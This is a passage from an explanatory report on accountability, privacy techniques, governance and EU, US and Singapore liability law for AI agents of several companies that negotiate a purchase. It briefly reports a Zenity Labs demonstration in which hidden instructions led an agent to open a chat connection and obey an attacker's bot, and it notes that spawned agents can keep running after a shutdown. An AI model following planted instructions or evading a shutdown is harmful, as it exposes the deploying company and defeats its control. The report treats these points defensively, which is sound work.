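The same method could work for payment mandates. Suppose the supplier offers 200 pumps for €48,000 and wants to know that the procurement agent may spend that much. Showing the mandate would reveal the agent's €50,000 limit, but the agent could instead prove that its limit is at least €48,000.

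A supplier that could ask for any number of proofs would still find the limit. It could identify any whole-euro limit up to €50,000 in 16 questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. The factory would have to refuse extra questions or allow a proof only for the final price.

The larger weakness is that a proof covers the number the agent committed to, which may not be the true one. The procurement agent could commit to a false limit of €60,000 and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the system that holds the real limit could sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also linked the proof to evidence from secure hardware about which program had read the number, but tested this only with a mock version of the service that certifies the hardware.

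Gopalakrishna designed the system for agents inside one organization and did not address the legal and identity problems between companies. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a related proof of concept in which an agent shows that it has permission for a request without revealing the private details behind that permission.

These proofs suit checks that companies can define in advance. They are less useful for investigating an unexpected problem, because an investigator who doesn't yet know why the pumps were late can't say which fact the supplier should prove.

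### Joint computation on private inputs

Joint computation, also called secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose the three hotels want to know how many rooms they have in total. Hotel A has 120 rooms, so it picks three random numbers that add up to 120, such as 500, −300 and −80. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hotels. Hotels B and C do the same with their own room counts. Each hotel then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 300, the total number of rooms, but no announcement reveals how many rooms any one hotel has.

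The result can still reveal an input. If Hotels A and B told each other their numbers, they could subtract them from 300 and learn that Hotel C has 80. A hotel could also enter a false number.

The Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol (AP3) adds joint computation to A2A. It currently includes one calculation, which finds the entries that two lists share. The compliance firm could use it to compare the names of the supplier's owners with a sanctions list without either side showing its whole list. The roadmap in LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Agent Privacy Preserving Protocol (AP3)* puts private pricing and negotiation in a second phase and a formal check of the protocol's security in a third. The examples published with AP3's *Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol* are demonstrations, not reports of business use.

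Another method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets one computer calculate with data it can't read. Forough and colleagues estimate that both methods take 100 to 10,000 times as much work as ordinary computation, which makes them impractical for live use of large language models. Two companies could jointly check whether the buyer's limit was above the seller's lowest price, but they couldn't yet run the whole negotiation this way.

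### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can protect a whole negotiation at much closer to normal speed. The processor runs a program in an area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running, so both companies can check the program before sending it their secrets.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes this for inventors and investors. An investor wants to see an invention before paying for it, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. Both sides' agents would negotiate inside the protected area. The two sides would receive any agreement the agents reached, and if there was none, the program would delete everything the agents said.

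This protection is useful only if the agents trust it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), an inventor's agent answered an investor's questions in 2,000 runs with ten models. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
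| It is in secure hardware, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed hardware check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. The hardware and its checks were simulated, and newer models may behave differently, but the results suggest that a company can't assume its agent will share information freely just because the hardware is secure.

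The hardware can also leak secrets. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists demonstrated attacks that extract them from a processor's timing and memory use. Forough and colleagues found no established framework for protecting a complete agent system. Checking a chain of agents that run on several secure machines is still an open problem.

The deletion creates a problem for investigators. If the supplier's agent lied about its stock and the negotiation then failed, the evidence would be gone. Even after a successful deal, the companies would receive only the agreement, so they might not be able to show how the agents reached it. The program could save an encrypted transcript for disputes, but the companies would have to decide who could open it.

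### An auditor with sealed access

One option is for each company to deposit encrypted logs that an outside auditor may open only in a dispute. To stop the auditor from reading them at other times, the companies could split the key so that nobody could open the logs alone. But a company that expected to lose the dispute could then refuse to supply its part of the key, unless the contract provided another way to get it.

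No published work appears to test this arrangement with agents' logs. In *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, Jing and Qi (2025) tested an auditor that never sees the messages. After an MCP session, an agent sends the auditor a hash of each message, the number of messages of each type, and a proof that the counts are correct. The auditor also learns which two agents talked and when.

The audit added less than 4.14% overhead to communication. But the test covered sessions of only eight messages, and the software was set up for messages of up to 64 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. An auditor can also learn little about meaning from the proof. For example, the auditor could confirm that the factory's agent had sent three requests of the right type, but not that the supplier had understood the deadline.

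The published method also leaves out the secret random value that would stop an auditor from guessing a price from its hash.

### What a hub gains and costs

A hub has access to more information than any of these methods would reveal to an investigator. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a central service's records identified the agent at fault far more often than A2A's records did.

The same view gives the hub power over everyone else. When the airline tells Hotel A that it has a better offer, Hotel A can't check the claim. A neutral platform would not need hotel rooms, but its operator would still see every bid. The operator could favor the hotels that paid it most, or raise its fees once hotels depended on the platform. Jing and Qi warn that many agent service providers already collect large amounts of communication data and analyze it to learn about their clients.

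Shared rules could forbid such behavior. Reid and colleagues describe environments in which several organizations agree on common rules, and each gives up the ability to control the whole system alone. A small supplier that never had much control might reasonably accept this in exchange for better records. A large buyer that is already at the center of its own deals has less to gain.

A hub is also an attractive target, since one break-in could expose every member's deals. A bug can also expose data without an attack, as one did in Asana's central server.

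The members could reduce both dangers by encrypting their messages so that the hub can deliver them but not read them. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested this kind of encryption on 914 invented scenarios, some of which passed data through several agents. The agents completed about 84% of the tasks correctly, and private data stayed private in every scenario. In 36 scenarios, data could go to the wrong agent in a chain of four hand-offs. The agents handled only about 48% of these correctly, but an agent that received data by mistake couldn't decrypt it.

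The perfect privacy score covers only data that someone labeled as private in advance. If a label is missing, the system stops instead of sending the data, which is safer but could delay an urgent order.

An encrypted hub would still track who took part and where each message went, so it might keep part of the advantage that Liu and colleagues found, though they didn't test this. That tracking would reveal which companies deal with each other, and the hub couldn't detect a cheaper seal in a revised pump offer. But it could store the encrypted messages, so if the factory claimed that the supplier's offer had arrived damaged, the two companies could decrypt the hub's copy and see what the supplier had sent.

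## Who answers for the whole chain, and who can demand the records?

Usually, nobody answers for a whole cross-company chain unless a contract or a marketplace gives someone that role. Each company generally answers for its own agent. A court can often order a company to hand over records, but only if the records still exist and the court has jurisdiction over the company. The EU's most specific rules on AI logs don't apply until December 2027, and they wouldn't cover an ordinary purchase of pumps.

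### Who can test, monitor and stop a chain

The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government sorts agent systems by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one company runs every agent. Under federated governance, several companies accept common rules, which they write together or take from a marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no common authority exists.

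| Arrangement | Who can test the combined system | Who can monitor patterns across it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | That company | That company | That company |
| Shared rules | The participants together, in a shared test environment | A platform or monitoring service that the rules provide for | Each company can stop its own agents; a platform can pause the exchanges it carries |
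| Strangers | Nobody; each company can test its own agents against simulated strangers | Nobody by default; volunteers can pool what they see | Each company can stop only its own agents |

Even a company that runs every agent has to plan how to stop them. If it shuts down an agent that has started other agents, those agents can keep running unless the shutdown signal reaches them or they have a time limit.

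A platform can look for patterns that no participant could see alone, such as hundreds of buyers' agents switching to the same seller at once. It can then slow or pause trading, as stock exchanges do. When the companies are strangers to one another, the operator of a tool registry could remove a harmful tool from its own service, but no single operator could stop it from spreading through all the other services. Reid and colleagues also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if halting a shared service interrupted other companies' business.

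The pump purchase could mix these arrangements. The factory and the supplier might trade under a marketplace's rules, while the supplier's agent finds a warehouse through an open registry. The marketplace could pause the sale but not the warehouse's agent.

A company can also leave the shared rules by accident. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then took messages from a bot the attacker controlled. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises Australian companies to assume that someone might attack or manipulate any agent that deals with strangers, and to limit what that agent can reach inside the company.

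The framework is based on a review of research and consultations with people in industry, not on tests of whether its arrangements reduce failures. The same work found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026, so much of the framework concerns systems that few companies have run.

### What joint testing and shared reports would require

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Gradient Institute's Tiberio Caetano as saying, "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." For example, testing the procurement agent alone could show that it respects its spending limit and looks for a compliance verdict before it buys, but not what happens when a real sales agent revises its offer between the verdict and the acceptance.

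Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers combined two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, and got vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. Both models are now old, and the study was about deliberate misuse of such combinations, so the figures don't predict how often business agents would fail together.

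To test the pump purchase together, the four companies would connect test copies of their systems in a closed environment with pretend money. They could then introduce faults at the hand-offs, such as a late reply, a damaged file or a cheaper seal in a revised offer. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring whether the combined system keeps the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers from it.

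The companies would have to agree on who supplies the copies, how closely these match the live systems and who sees the results. They would also need many runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If each of the four companies had three versions of its system in use, there would be 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take 1,620 runs for a single type of fault.

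The results would also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, then faces dozens of competitors six months later. A test can also miss behavior that an agent shows only when real money is at stake. If a company's partners refuse to take part, it can build imitations of their agents, but the test is then only as accurate as the company's guesses about how those agents behave.

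Companies can sometimes run joint monitoring without sharing raw records. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. A similar approach might reveal a supplier whose agent often changes offers after a compliance check, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as a change.

To share incident reports, the companies would have to agree in advance which failures to report, how quickly, and with which task identifiers and software versions. They would also need a contact at each company and someone to combine the reports. Such an agreement could have sped up OpenAI's warning to Services Australia about the Medicare portal breach.

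Existing public databases mostly collect incidents that are already public. Reid and colleagues note that reputational concerns keep companies from reporting the subtler failures they find internally. Nugteren explains that EU law will require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities. Each provider describes only what its own logs show, so no authority automatically receives a full account. Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI, proposes joint investigations and a way for outside researchers and users to report what they see.

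### EU rules on the value chain and logs

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas where a system's use can make it high-risk, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. AI in certain regulated products can also be high-risk. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list, so the agents in the pump example would probably fall outside the strictest duties.

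A system's purpose can make it high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. If the factory started using its procurement agent to screen job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form.

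For high-risk systems, the Act requires some cooperation along the chain. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a provider must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for its system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

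CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that the duty extends well beyond the company that sells the finished system. The duty would plausibly cover a tool server that a high-risk agent depends on. It fits a trading partner less well, because a company that sells pumps through its own agent isn't supplying part of the buyer's AI system.

The July 2026 amendments added detail on what the original provider must do when a second company turns its system into a high-risk one. The provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may make its system high-risk. The duty does not override trade secret protection.

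The European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Providers have a similar duty for logs under their control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Regulators can request a provider's logs, but the EU AI Act does not give a trading partner a general right to read them. A deployer whose agent runs on someone else's computers may control only part of the record.

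None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Steptoe says the July amendments delayed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the rules on logs and the value chain. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the difficulties to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their oversight bodies.

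Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Nugteren points out that this rule doesn't require a provider to reveal that several agents shaped an answer. The code of practice for general-purpose models asks vendors to evaluate whether their models tend to collude or miscoordinate, but testing one model can't reveal problems that arise only when it interacts with another.

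According to Nugteren, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company couldn't escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five small agents. But the guidelines don't cover harm from separately controlled agents that share no such purpose. In 2025, researchers had already proposed a broader rule, under which a high degree of autonomy would make a system high-risk whatever its use.

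### The revised Product Liability Directive

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agent providers face alongside the AI Act. The directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

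The directive does little for the factory, because only natural persons can claim. They can recover losses from injury, from damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and from destruction of data unless it has any professional use. If the pumps leaked and stopped production, the factory would need another legal basis for a claim. A worker injured by a burst pump could use the directive to claim against the pump's manufacturer.

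Its rules on evidence address the problem of partial views more directly. An injured person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

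The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the unproven element is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence.

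If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. That company can then seek a share from the others. The injured person therefore doesn't have to work out how much blame each agent bears. But this doesn't make every company in a chain liable. For example, a payment firm that correctly paid for a dangerous pump isn't liable as its manufacturer.

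The directive's disclosure rules cover only claims under the directive. A separate EU proposal on AI liability would have helped claimants in fault-based cases, including by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Most disputes between companies therefore remain under national contract and liability law.

### Contracts and courts in the United States

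US contract law already recognizes deals between programs. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person reviewing each action. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it or read the terms.

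Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court also can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company that the contract would bind. These laws treat the agent as a tool of the company that uses it, so the agent can't be a defendant.

In the hypothetical server purchase, the buyer would probably be bound by a deal above its new limit, because the seller had no way to know about the change. The buyer would have a better case if the seller had known, or if the marketplace's rules allowed the buyer to cancel.

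No US court appears to have ruled yet on who pays when AI agents from two companies make a bad deal. Older cases suggest that a company can't avoid liability just by blaming its computer. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated after an accident.

A company that supplies the software may also face a claim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday as the legal agent of employers that used its screening software. This early ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

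Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In the best-known decision on a chatbot, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. The case involved only one company's chatbot and one customer, so the tribunal didn't have to trace the error through a chain.

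US courts give the parties to a lawsuit unusually broad access to each other's records. Under the federal rules of discovery, a company can request relevant electronic records that its opponent has or controls. These can include records held by a cloud company if the opponent has the right to obtain them. It can also subpoena records from companies that are not part of the lawsuit. The judge can refuse a disproportionate request or restrict who may read trade secrets.

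Courts have already used these powers to obtain AI logs. In May 2025, a judge overseeing copyright litigation in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A similar order could preserve records of a sales agent's model calls, but only those that the vendor hadn't yet deleted.

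### Singapore's approach to several agents

Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to Nugteren, it recognizes that new risks can arise when several agents interact, and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Reid and colleagues cite two measures from the framework that would help with a cross-company chain. Companies can map in advance which data will cross their boundaries, and label each piece of information with its origin so that an investigator can later trace it.

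The framework doesn't specify who pays for a loss, but a Singapore court has ruled on a contract between two programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange's operator reversed the trades the next day. The Court of Appeal held that the operator had broken its contract, which did not allow it to cancel completed trades.

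The operator argued that the trades rested on a mistake the seller must have known about. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program followed fixed rules and would always respond the same way to the same input. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a language model, whose operator may not be able to predict its offers.

The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, suggested another test in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. A company could not rely on an action by another company's system if it knew, or should have known, that the system's owner could not reasonably have expected that action. The rule has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

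### The factory after a wrongful purchase

Suppose the factory's agent accepts the revised offer with the cheaper seal and pays €48,000 for 200 pumps. The pumps leak, and the factory wants its money back.

| Company | Possible claim | Main difficulty | Records the factory would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The pumps don't match the contract, or the offer was misleading | The accepted offer may have named the cheaper seal | Every version of the offer, and the sales agent's reasoning |
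| Compliance firm | It checked the offer carelessly | Its verdict may have been correct for the earlier offer | The version it checked, and its verdict |
| Payment firm | It paid without authority | The procurement agent used valid credentials | The payment request and credentials |
| Company that supplied the procurement agent | The software failed to notice the new version | The contract may limit the claim, and the factory may have set up the agent badly | Software versions, settings and test results |
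| Model vendor | The model or service was faulty | The vendor may have deleted the model calls, and its terms may limit the claim | Inputs and outputs from the purchase |

The factory's strongest claim would usually be against the supplier, because they have a contract. If the supplier hid the change, or the contract required the original seal, the factory could have a good case. But if the revised offer clearly named the cheaper seal and the factory's agent accepted it, the factory might not be able to win a claim against anyone, because it had both versions of the offer and could have compared them.

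The factory would find it harder to pursue the warehouse company, because it usually has no contract with a company that its supplier hired. It might not even know the warehouse company's name until the supplier disclosed it. If the warehouse's false stock report delayed the order, the factory would normally claim against the supplier, which could then claim against the warehouse.

The records the factory can get depend as much on the country as on the legal claim. A US court could order broad discovery from the supplier and subpoena the other companies. Many European courts expect a party to identify the documents it wants. A German court, for example, can order either side or an outsider to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to. That would help the factory get the compliance verdict, but it would not normally allow a search through all the sales agent's logs.

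A US court can penalize a company for losing logs or other electronic records that it should have kept once it expected a lawsuit. The harshest penalties, such as assuming that the missing records were unfavorable, require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days, before anyone complained, would usually avoid a penalty. As soon as the factory discovers the leak, it should therefore ask every company to preserve its records.

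The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap. It requires defendants to disclose only the evidence they have, so a company that never recorded its agent's decisions may have nothing to disclose. An injured person could still ask the court to presume a defect because proof is excessively difficult. A product can also count as defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires, but the AI Act won't require one for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

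If the supplier is in another EU country, the factory's court can request evidence through an EU procedure. Outside the EU, it may have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, under which one country's court asks another's for help. Many of the convention's members limit requests for documents before a trial. Section 1782, a US law, is a more direct way to get evidence in the United States, because it lets a federal court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. A European factory could try to use it to get evidence from a Californian model vendor.

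Under the Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a product whose manufacturer is based outside the EU can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU, and in some cases against the company that stored and shipped the product. For an ordinary contract claim, the factory has no substitute defendant unless it negotiated one.

### What contracts and payment rules add

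Contracts could close many of these gaps before a dispute. The factory could require its supplier to keep records of every offer and hand-off for two years, to impose the same terms on the warehouse, and to give an independent auditor access after a serious failure. These terms would create a right to the records even where a court had no broad power to order their disclosure.

Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* that agents today rarely come with comparable promises. They say agents advertise their abilities in informal, unverified language, without binding contracts about those abilities or enforced standards of service. The researchers want to build such standards, and their position paper doesn't measure how many commercial contracts contain them.

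Model vendors' standard terms commonly cap the vendor's liability at roughly the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the factory had paid €6,000, such a cap would leave at least €42,000 of its €48,000 loss uncovered. The vendors' confidentiality terms would also prevent them from simply giving the factory the records of the supplier's half of the negotiation.

The AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers. Smaller companies could use these terms as a starting point.

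The payment firm faces stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to have the right to inspect and audit any outside technology supplier they depend on for a critical function. The payment firm could therefore have the right to audit the company that runs its server, but the factory would not have that right.

Marketplace rules can do more because every participant has to accept them. Reid and colleagues suggest that these rules name arbitrators, define what counts as evidence and allow time to cancel expensive deals. An operator should also set out its own powers in advance, as the Singapore case shows. The exchange may have had an understandable reason to reverse the trades, but the reversal was a breach of contract under its own terms.

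Under payment rules, who bears a loss depends mainly on whether the customer authorized the payment, not on whether the purchase was sensible. EU law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment and to prove that it authenticated a disputed one. Businesses can agree to weaker protection. In the United States, a business may have to bear the loss from an unauthorized transfer if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure.

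None of this gives the factory its €48,000 back if its agent used valid credentials to pay for the wrong pumps. A signed payment mandate could weaken or strengthen the factory's case for recovering the money, depending on whether the purchase fell within the mandate's terms.

Card companies have begun to mark purchases by agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognize that an agent made a purchase. That would help an investigator tell an agent's purchase from its owner's, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the product.

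### One answerable party, or each for its own part?

Some proposals would let the injured party recover the full loss from one company. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed this for products and services that several companies provide as a single unit. If a victim could show that the unit caused the harm but not which part had failed, each company would be liable for the full loss. The companies could then divide the loss among themselves.

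The main argument for this rule is that the victim shouldn't have to solve a problem the companies created. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, A2A's own records were usually not enough to identify the agents at fault. A company that expects to pay for the whole chain also has a reason to choose careful partners, buy insurance and demand good logs.

But the company that pays may not have been able to prevent the failure. If the factory had to answer for everyone, it would be responsible for a warehouse agent that it couldn't inspect and might not know existed. A small firm could refuse to join a chain because another firm's mistake might bankrupt it. The expert group's rule would also be hard to apply to companies that never offered a joint service and whose agents interacted for a single purchase.

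Alternatively, each company could answer for what it controls. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides duties along the AI value chain using principles that include control and foreseeability. Nugteren would likewise assign responsibility by what each company can see. Model vendors would document how their models behave with other agents, while the companies that build and use the agents would test them in their actual setting.

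This gives each company a reason to fix its own faults, and it seems fairer to a compliance firm that correctly checked the offer it received. But it works only if someone can find the fault. If the factory and the supplier understood "deadline" differently, each could show that its agent had followed its instructions, and the loss might stay with the factory.

The two approaches can work together. A consumer or an injured worker has little power to negotiate over logs, which is a strong reason to let that person recover the full loss from one liable company. Businesses can allocate their losses by contract, and a supplier often already answers to its customer for its subcontractors. The factory could recover from the supplier, which could then recover from the warehouse if it had the records to prove its case.

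Companies could also agree by contract to presume that a company was at fault if it failed to keep the records it had promised. That would discourage companies from deleting them. A company should be able to rebut this presumption, though, because another company's agent may have made the mistake.
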